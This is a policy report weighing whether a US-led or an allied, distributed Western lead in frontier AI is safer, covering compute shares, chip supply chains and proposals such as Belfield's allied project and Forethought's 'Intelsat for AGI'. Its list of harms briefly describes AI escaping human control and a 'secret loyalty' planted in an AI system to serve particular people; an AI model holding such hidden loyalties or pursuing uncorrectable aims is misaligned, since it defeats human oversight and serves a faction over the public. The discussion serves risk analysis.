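# Whether a US-led or a distributed Western advantage in AI is safer, and what the answer depends on

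## What is being compared, and what "safer" means

Advanced artificial intelligence may give the states that lead in it a large advantage over others in wealth, science and military power. American companies build most of the leading systems, and firms in allied countries make much of the equipment those systems run on. If the West gains such an advantage, the US government could hold it and be free to use it as it chose, or allied democracies could hold enough of it between them to restrain the United States and one another. "The West" is a political label here and includes Japan and South Korea as well as Europe and North America.

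Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do, and superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Many writers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that starts when AI does the research that improves AI.

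The idea that a country should race for AI to shape the world's future became prominent in 2024. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, mainly credits the essays *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In Amodei's essay, the lead already belonged to a coalition of democracies rather than a single country.

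### How large an advantage

A strategic advantage is a technological, economic or military lead large enough to limit what other states can refuse. Its holder can get better terms in a negotiation or make a rival back down in a crisis, but still has to bargain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a much larger lead, one that would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination".

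A state can be far stronger than its opponents and still fall well short of world domination. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States outclassed its enemies by every material measure and failed to get the governments it wanted. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes what a world-dominating lead might look like. In its scenario, a project automates more than 99% of the economy, quickly builds an army, disarms every other military power without bloodshed and stops anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, is more cautious about even the first step, because a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might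 sometimes fail to.

There is a separate dispute over how large the lead would be and how long it would last. It matters here because a larger lead raises the stakes of choosing between a US-led and a distributed advantage. Allies can refuse a partner that merely bargains from strength, but they could not refuse one that was able to disarm them.

### Who holds it

Under a US-led advantage, the US government alone has the final say. Allies may still benefit from military protection or cheap access to the best systems, but they cannot stop a decision they oppose. A distributed Western advantage gives them a way to stop one. It comes in three forms.

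Shared control means one AI project whose main decisions need the consent of several governments. Forethought sketches a version in which a coalition of democracies runs the project with fixed, weighted votes. The members would start on interim terms and have to renegotiate them later, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did.

Separate capability means that allies own and run frontier AI outside US control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" pool computing power, researchers and data to train frontier models that none could afford alone.

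Supply leverage means that allies have no frontier AI but control something the US project needs. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the Dutch-made machines that print the most advanced chips unless the US gave it access to the resulting AI.

People often use a phrase such as "a coalition of democracies" for different kinds of distributed advantage, and it can even cover a US-led one. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a scenario called "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". In it, companies in several countries build AGI, European regulators align their rules with American ones, and allies help to keep chips from China and Russia. The United States becomes the global leader, and nothing in the scenario lets an ally overrule it.

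The three forms also depend on different facts. A vote in a shared project matters only if Washington honours it after the project succeeds. Separate capability depends on money and chips, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the chips would in practice be American, so allied AI could start out dependent on the country it is supposed to balance. Supply leverage requires a supplier that the United States cannot quickly replace or coerce. One form can also weaken another. Forethought notes that a multilateral project could include the whole chip supply chain, which would leave fewer outsiders with anything to withhold. So we can learn very little about whether a jointly governed project would hold together from evidence that, say, Europe could train a frontier model. But each form restrains the United States only if it is a binding constraint, meaning a limit that still holds when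 the US government wants to break it.

### Five harms

*The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke (2025) wrote with Gideon Futerman, describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence: great-power conflict, loss of control and concentration of power. Concentration of power can mean a faction taking over a country or a country taking over others, and an arrangement that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the other. "Safer" therefore has five parts here, because this report treats those two as separate dangers and adds the spread of dangerous technology.

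1. AI that escapes human control. Developers in a hurry cut corners on safety, and a very capable system ends up pursuing aims that nobody can correct.
2. War with a rival. A state that expects to lose the race for good has a motive to strike first. It can act on that fear even if the advantage it dreads was never attainable.
3. Seizure of power inside a country. A president, a group of officials or a company's leadership uses AI to get free of elections, courts and colleagues. One route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve particular people.
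4. Domination of other countries. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between two bad positions. States that adopt foreign AI risk theft of their data, worse terms of trade or a sudden cut-off, while states that hold back from it fall behind in productivity and military strength.
5. Spread of dangerous capabilities to outsiders. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists physical attacks and cyberattacks by rogue actors among the main risks.

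An arrangement can reduce one of these risks and make another worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western AGI development into a single project. With no Western competitors, developers would have less reason to rush, which would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But competitors also have the skill and motive to expose one another's malpractice, and a commercial need to sell their best systems widely. Without them, a small group could more easily keep the most powerful AI to itself or plant a secret loyalty undetected. The effect on theft is unclear, because a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources to do it, but would be a more valuable target. China might respond to the merger by speeding up. Forethought's best guess was that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate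 power, though Forethought was very uncertain about this.

That analysis is about the number of projects, which is separate from the number of governments with a say. Shared control means one project and several governments, while separate capability means more than one of each. A US-led advantage could involve a single national project or several competing American companies, and its risks depend partly on which.

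Adding governments also makes some harms less likely and others more likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* expects a project under several governments to be less prone to autocracy, since the others can oppose a member that turns authoritarian. But the project would still exclude some countries, and if they thought it was becoming a world government, they would have reason to steal the weights, skimp on safety to catch up, or attack. There is no common scale for adding up the five harms, so someone who mostly fears a Chinese victory and someone who mostly fears an American dictatorship could agree on every probability and still prefer different arrangements.

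### Who has the computing power

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is the easiest part of the lead to count. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures originally come from Epoch AI, a research group that had counted large clusters of AI chips by location as of May 2025. The blueprint puts the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, China at 231,000, and the other six G7 countries at 79,000 combined.

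These numbers rest on a small sample. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. The clusters behind the blueprint's figures therefore contain less than a tenth of the world's total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same kind of cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

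Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* avoids some of this by following chips through customs records. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute has been rising. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the count. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

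Ownership of AI compute is distinct from its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates were equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025 (median estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to around 8%.

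America's allies start with very little computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026) found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to contain less computing power combined than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. It found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. This is mainly a problem for separate capability, because a government can hold a vote in a shared project, or control a vital supplier, without hosting any data centres.

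### Who makes the chips

Allies are much stronger further back in the chain. An American company typically designs an AI chip. A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers, using light-sensitive chemicals and machines that project patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Another plant joins the finished pieces to stacks of fast memory in a single package. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an online analysis whose percentages are best taken as rough, gives this division of the work:

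| Step | Main firms | Place | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States | 61% of world chip-design revenue |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands | Sole maker |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | Several Japanese firms | Japan | Over 90% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | 88% |
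| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan | 75% |

Better-documented sources support the central entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that almost all AI computing power flows through one Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer* shows TSMC supplying both the advanced wafers and the packaging for the leading chip designers. Pavel and colleagues conclude that the United States cannot keep the materials for AGI from its adversaries without allied cooperation. Some of that cooperation is now formal. The Netherlands joined a US-led chip alliance in June 2026, according to Martindale's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (2026).

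The table lists firms, but a firm's home government does not automatically control it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where the supplying company has its headquarters and where the work happens. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four involve production in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. The locations of production are also changing. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, although Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* reported in October 2026 that new American factories still depend on a global supply chain. This leaves open whether allied governments could use their places in that chain to put pressure on Washington.

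### If neither arrangement comes about

Both arrangements require a Western lead, and the choice between them could affect whether there is one. An arrangement that looks safe once the West is ahead is much less appealing if it hands the lead to China. Pavel and colleagues describe a future of that kind, in which centralised development empowers Beijing. It is one of eight futures they built from existing research and 26 interviews, which they chose for their impact and do not present as forecasts.

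Private companies might also hold the lead, with no government in charge. The ownership figures make this a real possibility. Forethought still considers a company less likely than a state to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. If the government acted too late, a chief executive or a small group of shareholders would control the most powerful AI.

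There may also be no lead. In another of RAND's eight futures, "Cold War 2", the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI and compete for influence while each tries to deny the other resources. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI weakens both countries. In "The Corked Bottle" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing", development stops before anyone reaches AGI, in the second case because of war.

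## The case for a US advantage with a free hand

Supporters of a US-led advantage doubt that a world without a leader in AI would last. They expect an intelligence explosion to let whoever is ahead pull further ahead, so they think the practical choice is who leads.

1. Some state will gain a commanding lead, and no treaty is likely to prevent it.
2. A clear lead gives its holder time to make advanced AI safe before a rival catches up.
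3. Only a single government can decide quickly enough, guard the model weights and make everyone else accept limits.
4. The United States is the only democracy with the means to do this.

The first two steps support any Western lead, but the case for giving the United States a free hand depends on the third and fourth.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the view behind the first step the "dominance doctrine". People who hold it expect superintelligence within a few years and assume that its builders will be able to control it. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do a great deal of human work without giving any country weapons that beat all others, so no country would have a commanding lead. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" also expect rapid progress but think nobody will know how to control superintelligence in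 time, so winning the race would gain a country nothing. This last objection is harder for supporters of a US lead to answer, because it starts from most of their own assumptions. They reply that a leader with time to spare could slow down and work on the control problem.

### How a lead could buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people.

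His safety argument is mostly about the size of the lead. He expected that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, developers might need to stop for six months to check that they could trust their systems, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. After a six-month pause, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would be four months behind. If the second country's government believed that second place was permanent, it would almost certainly not pause.

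Aschenbrenner thought a treaty could not provide the same breathing space. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a little cheating would be enough to win, and each side would expect the other to cheat.

But a lead makes AI safer only if its holder is willing to give some of it up. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on cooperation with AI companies because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. The cooperation was to be voluntary, so it would have reduced the lead only slightly. The revised order he signed on 2 June lets companies voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models. This is one episode, and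 supporters of a US advantage can fairly reply that a president would have been even less willing to slow down if the US were level with China. Still, the episode suggests that a government can come to value the lead for its own sake, in which case a longer lead would not produce more safety work.

### What Aschenbrenner gives the allies

Aschenbrenner wants "an alliance of democracies" to have the lead, and calls an American-led coalition probably the safest path. Within that coalition, he says the United States in particular must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He also wants the computing clusters to be on American soil. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he thinks it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits, and promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they accept limits on dangerous AI.

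He describes no vote or veto for the allies. A supporter of shared control could accept nearly everything else in his account, including the fear of China and the need for a healthy lead. The two would disagree about who decides when the allies are divided, for example over whether to pause for six months, what to offer Beijing, or whether to attack a data centre in a country that refuses the limits.

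Some of his own reasoning suggests that there should be more than one decision-maker. He supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and he trusts competition, experiment and error correction to find out. He relies on the American constitution to preserve these after the United States has won. If the constitution failed to do so, no ally would have the power to step in.

Events since 2024 have partly matched his account. He complained that Washington had hardly begun to treat AGI as a matter of national security, expected China to become a serious competitor, and warned that American companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. In *U.S. Foreign Policy*, an analysis for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Allard and Blum write that unexpected progress by the Chinese company DeepSeek pushed the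 Trump administration to speed up its plans. They also list Pentagon contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. The government has become a large customer of these companies, but they still build the frontier systems themselves.

### Official policy

The Trump administration has aimed at dominance from the start. In January 2025 it ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The AI Action Plan followed in July. The government's summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

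*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a White House executive order that accompanied that month's plan, called for the worldwide adoption of American AI to "strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". Allies would buy American systems and follow American standards. In December 2025 Trump ordered a legal campaign against AI laws passed by US states. The aim of that order was to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance", as quoted by Rubin, Gass and colleagues, a group of lawyers who analysed it.

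The clearest official statement of a US-led advantage is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum does not define "decisive", and most of it concerns how quickly the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, so it would be a mistake to equate the word with Bostrom's world-dominating lead. Only one provision mentions allies. It requires the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging them on foreign AI threats and to share intelligence findings "as appropriate".

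Two other provisions affect whether anyone outside the government could restrain it. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. The administration also wants a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". Neither provision mentions allied governments as a danger, but a supply chain that nobody could cut would leave the Netherlands or Japan unable to pressure the US by withholding supplies.

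The Arms Control Association saw signs of a more cautious approach in 2026. But on 29 September, technology executives met Trump at the White House and agreed to an AI accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

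Official policy therefore matches Aschenbrenner's argument only in part. It aims for an American lead, as he does, and leaves final decisions to Washington. But he wanted the lead so that the United States could use some of it for safety and then impose limits on the rest of the world. The memorandum requires reliable and controllable systems for American forces, but contains no plan to slow down at a critical moment or to offer rivals a settlement. Someone could accept his case for a free hand and still doubt that this government is acting on it.

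### Spies

A lead held jointly by several democracies could provide as much time as an American one, so the case for a free hand rests on reasons to think that adding governments does harm. One is that consultation takes time, and an intelligence explosion could squeeze years of progress into months. Another is that each added government brings more people who know the secrets and perhaps more sites where a spy could steal them.

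The risk of a serious leak can grow quickly as more governments join a project. If each government had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak each year, a project with five governments would face an annual risk of about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5% for a project with one. The 5% is invented, but the risk rises with each added government whatever the figure, because the weakest member can lose everyone's secrets, however careful the others are.

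Klaus Fuchs is the standard example of how a country that admits an ally to a secret project also takes on the ally's vetting mistakes. Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and later became a British subject. In 1943 he went to the United States with the British scientists who joined the atomic bomb project. British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans had accepted their word. He worked at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American design.

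However, Americans at Los Alamos spied too. Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York, independently told Soviet intelligence about the plutonium bomb, and David Greenglass, a machinist in the US Army, passed on sketches of its parts. An all-American project would have kept Fuchs out but not Hall or Greenglass. It might still have slowed the Soviet Union down, because Fuchs knew more than they did and each spy's reports helped to confirm the others'. The episode shows that foreign partners can add to the risk of spying, but that the risk was already high without them.

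Allies also have a long record of sharing secrets. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged signals intelligence for decades in the partnership known as Five Eyes. Leaks have come from both the United States and its allies. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold shared intelligence to Russia, and Edward Snowden, an American contractor, took a vast number of files in 2013. The members evidently think the benefits outweigh the leaks. Model weights are harder to share safely, because one stolen copy is a complete working system, while one stolen intelligence report is only a small part of what the partners know.

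The secrecy argument counts most against a distributed advantage when allies have separate capability, because each ally that trained frontier AI would have its own weights to protect. Under shared control, the partners could keep the weights at one guarded site and let foreign officials vote without having access to them. Supply leverage adds almost nothing to the risk of leaks, since a Dutch company can make chipmaking machines without access to a model.

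Guarding the weights would not be enough, because people carry research ideas in their heads. Aschenbrenner thought someone could explain the essential recipe for an advanced model in a one-hour call. So it is important to vet everyone who knows the recipe, and foreign partners in a shared project would want some of their own scientists to know it.

The best objection to the secrecy argument comes from Aschenbrenner's description of American companies. In 2024 he considered it trivial for China to infiltrate them, although they answered to one government and their weak security could not be blamed on allied partners. In a memorandum two years later, the White House told agencies to help "willing" companies protect the most advanced American AI, including through personnel vetting, joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and better security at data centres.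 As long as this protection is optional, better security at home may do more to prevent theft than keeping allies out.

### Enforcing limits

Even a perfectly guarded American project would not stop other countries from building dangerous AI. Better methods make it cheaper each year to train a system of a given ability, so a system that only a superpower can build today may later be within reach of a small state, and eventually a terrorist group.

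Whether the spread of dangerous AI systems is a disaster depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. A defender against engineered diseases has to prepare for every likely pathogen and protect a whole population, while an attacker needs only one that works and could release two at once. Deterrence helps against a few states with governments and cities to lose. It is much less reliable against many states, and it may not work at all on people who do not mind dying. If defence cannot keep up, the remaining option is to stop dangerous systems from spreading. That requires someone strong enough to inspect data centres, punish countries that refuse and, as a last resort, shut down their projects by force.

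Aschenbrenner gives the example of North Korea, which the US government believes has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to engineer organisms. He suggests that a shortage of top scientists may be holding the programme back, and that millions of superintelligent AI researchers would remove that limit. Supporters of a free hand add that an enforcer must be able to act even when some coalition members object. If every ally had a veto, a country that wanted to build forbidden AI would need to win over only one of them.

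People who think defence can keep up with attack reject the argument's starting premise. Encryption has usually favoured the defender, and governments can prepare for some biological attacks by monitoring waste water and screening DNA orders. But a single cheap weapon with no defence would be enough for the supporters' case, and nobody can yet rule one out.

A more serious objection is that the enforcer, though necessary, may not have to be a single government. Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent the treaty system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he says American military power ultimately upheld. But the United States negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, an enemy of equal power, and Britain was also a main sponsor of the treaty. The two superpowers agreed because neither wanted more nuclear states. So the treaty is better evidence for enforcement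 by several powers with a common interest than for enforcement by one. It also failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building nuclear weapons, though supporters of a free hand could blame those failures on the lack of a dominant enforcer.

The United States would need allied help with enforcement in any case, because its allies are part of the chip supply chain. It could try to replace that help with force, but only if its lead were far larger than it is now.

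A government strong enough to close any AI project in the world could also make other demands. Amadori and colleagues note that a state which used its advantage to stop all rival AI programmes would make its own dominance permanent. A rival that expected this might attack first. Enforcement by a single government could therefore reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities while making domination of other countries more likely. Someone who expects cheap weapons of mass destruction may accept that trade-off, but it is a poor one if defence turns out to be manageable.

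### Why the United States

The last step of the argument is that the United States has the means to lead. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and no other democracy has comparable developers, investors or armed forces. The administration also claims that the country can be trusted. In the June memorandum, Trump based trust in the American military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. That accountability is to American voters, so it offers little reassurance to foreign governments, which have no part in choosing the president.

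One can accept the argument about means but reject the claim about trust. In his March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht called the American project "the best realistic bet we have" but thought the world was not getting nearly the best version of it. He was writing just after the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts, when some Europeans hoped to persuade the company to leave the United States.

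Leicht thought there was no chance of moving Anthropic to Europe. Europe had too little computing power to replace what Anthropic used in America, and the EU's planned "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, would not operate before 2028. Anthropic also needed American investors for its coming stock market listing. If it tried to leave, the US government could use export controls to cut it off from its American chips.

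So Leicht proposed a hedge within the American project. US companies would move a sizeable minority of their computing power and business to allied democracies, giving those countries a backup and a credible threat if the United States overreached. A country that hosted Anthropic's data centres, for example, could shut them down if the company broke a promise to supply it with frontier AI. This is closest to supply leverage, and Leicht did not expect it to make the allies equals. Washington could still pressure them, and he wanted it to keep some power to forbid technology transfers.

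His position is difficult for both camps. Anyone who wants the US to have a completely free hand has to explain why a government that can damage one of its own leading AI companies should face no outside pressure. Those who prefer separate capability need to show how the allies would get the computing power in time.

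## The case for one project controlled by several allies

Leicht's hedge would give allies some leverage over an American project but no part in running it. Supporters of shared control want allied governments inside the project, with a say in what it builds and when it releases the results. They agree with much of the case for a US lead, including that the West should be far enough ahead to slow down when AI becomes dangerous and that the model weights should be heavily guarded. But they do not want a single president to control a project that could end up stronger than every government.

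Of the two most detailed proposals, one treats advanced AI like a joint weapons programme and the other like a jointly owned utility.

### An AI project modelled on a fighter jet

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposed that the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies form a partnership to build very large computing clusters and train frontier AI on them, eventually reaching AGI. He also wanted AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

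People often call this kind of project "a CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thought the comparison misleading, because CERN's work has little military use and rivals can safely take part. He preferred a comparison with the F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States developed with allied money. Its foreign partners belonged to three tiers, which reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for contracts and how soon it got aircraft.

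The AI partnership would begin with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one frontier model there under strict testing. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. Private developers would then have to join the partnership or settle for smaller models, even without a government ban.

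Belfield ranked this partnership against a private project and a national one on seven properties:

| Property | Allied project | National project | Private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Safe | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Non-adversarial | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Peaceful | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Hard to misuse | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Secure | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Feasible | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

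"Secure" here means hard to steal from. "Safe" means nobody releases a system until tests show it is under control. A "non-adversarial" project avoids a race in which developers cut corners, and a "peaceful" one does not provoke a conflict. Misuse includes a government using AI against its own democracy.

Companies did badly on safety and security because they face pressure to release products early and cannot protect secrets as well as a state can. A national project came first on security because it could impose the strictest vetting, but it would frighten other countries and concentrate power at home. The allied project would have the backing of several elected governments and a clearer lead over China, though it would be the hardest to set up.

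The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, not measurements. They give only the order of the options, so the allied project might be far safer than a national one or only slightly safer. Its five first places also overlap, since "non-adversarial" and "peaceful" both depend largely on how rivals see the project. Its last place on feasibility should carry more than a seventh of the weight, because an allied project that never starts provides none of the other benefits.

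### What the US would gain and give up

Belfield argued that including allies would benefit the United States in three ways, the first of which is cost. He estimated that a training run 10,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of top-end chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

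He compared this with the F-35, whose research and development he put at $400 billion. That figure is much too high. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) gives about $71 billion for developing the airframe, out of a total of $485 billion for developing and buying the American aircraft and their engines. Most of the money went on buying aircraft, whereas a partner in an AI project would have to pay for an enormous cluster before anyone knew what the resulting system could do, which is harder to justify to a parliament.

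The second benefit is access to allies' resources. Allies are part of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have many AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap or plentiful electricity. Belfield thought this gave allies some bargaining power, since they could threaten to combine these resources in a project without the US. He did not think the threat was very strong, because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection and he doubted that Britain or France would protect them instead.

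Belfield's third benefit is greater scrutiny. An allied AI project would need budgets from several parliaments, so its officials would have to present evidence and defend their plans. The US government, by contrast, hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress, the Cabinet and even the vice-president. Belfield expected the scrutiny to produce more careful decisions and make it harder for one leader to use the AI against democracy at home. He also thought rivals would be less afraid of a surprise attack.

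He saw two disadvantages, which were that the US would have to share decisions and access, and that more people could leak secrets. To limit leaks, he would keep the clusters in the United States and put American security officials in charge of guarding them and vetting staff. Partners could use the finished model through a central service, though they might prefer that licensed organisations at home run their own copies. That would be quicker for users but would create more copies to steal.

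### How much the partners could refuse

Belfield considered giving partners equal votes, weighting votes by funding, and requiring consensus. He thought any of these could lead to gridlock or leave the United States in the minority, so he expected Washington to make the final decisions, with allies only "notified and consulted". On that description, his partnership is a US-led advantage that allies help pay for but do not control.

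He thought the partners would still be able to object or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. The F-35 programme shows that such pressure can work. In 2006 several partners, led by Britain, attacked American limits on sharing technology and threatened to withdraw. FlightGlobal reported that Britain signed the next agreement that December, after Washington assured it of the technology it needed to operate its jets independently.

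But the United States can also remove a partner. In July 2019 it expelled Turkey, one of the eight allies that first joined the F-35 programme, for buying a Russian air defence system. American officials feared Russia could use the system to study the F-35's stealth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), the expulsion may have cost Turkey billions of dollars in industrial work. Seven years later Turkey was asking to buy 40 of the aircraft, and President Trump said he would consider it.

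Partners that stay in the F-35 programme also depend on the US. *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, dismisses the rumour that Washington has a "kill switch" for allied jets, but says the US could achieve much the same result more slowly by cutting off spare parts, software and mission data.

Britain won its assurances before it signed, when the US still wanted its signature. A partner in an AI project would probably also have the most leverage at the start, when the project needed its money, researchers or equipment. Once AGI was running in American data centres, the partner's departure would harm the US far less, although a supplier of chipmaking machines would keep some influence for as long as the project needed new chips. This undercuts Belfield's ranking of a joint project first for legitimacy and resistance to misuse, since both depend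 on several governments having real influence over the project.

### Intelsat for AGI

A second proposal would give allies formal powers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty. The design is mainly meant to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The monopoly would let the developers slow down without a competitor overtaking them.

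The nine founding members would be the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and four that supply important parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and companies could join later by buying shares, but companies would get no vote. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. This is awkward because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips but would have none of the founders' special powers.

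Votes would depend on ownership. The US would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. These countries would also get cheap access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. The author hoped that outsiders with a share in the project's success would have less reason to steal its weights or race against it.

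A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that letting the US "call the shots day to day" is meant to win American support and keep bureaucracy down. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal though not in the draft treaty, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The treaty lists nine kinds. Among them are:

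- choosing the company that builds the AI
- limiting what its developers may train it to do, for example by forbidding loyalty to one country or person
- deploying a model or releasing its weights
- deciding whether a country is in good standing
- enforcing or amending the treaty

The list does not include starting or pausing a training run. Members would need a two-thirds vote to agree on a policy for developing AI responsibly, and that policy could contain rules about when to stop. If it did not, the US could decide alone whether to use the time the monopoly was supposed to provide.

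To protect the monopoly, the project would bar members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without its approval. That is about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Members would also have to show that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project's own training runs might be three or ten times larger than otherwise. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

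The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought thinks people would design a better system after more reflection and with advanced AI to help them. It also opposes giving each country votes in proportion to its population, because a country might then create millions of digital citizens to take control.

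The author thought a coalition was less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship, for two reasons. First, each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. Second, few democratic leaders want unlimited power, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that five or more did would be less than 0.1%.

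Those numbers are invented, and real leaders are not independent, because authoritarian movements spread between countries. More importantly, the argument works best when members have roughly equal votes. With 52% of the votes, the American president would always be the median voter on ordinary questions. Protection therefore has to come from the rules for major decisions and from physical safeguards in case the US ignores those rules.

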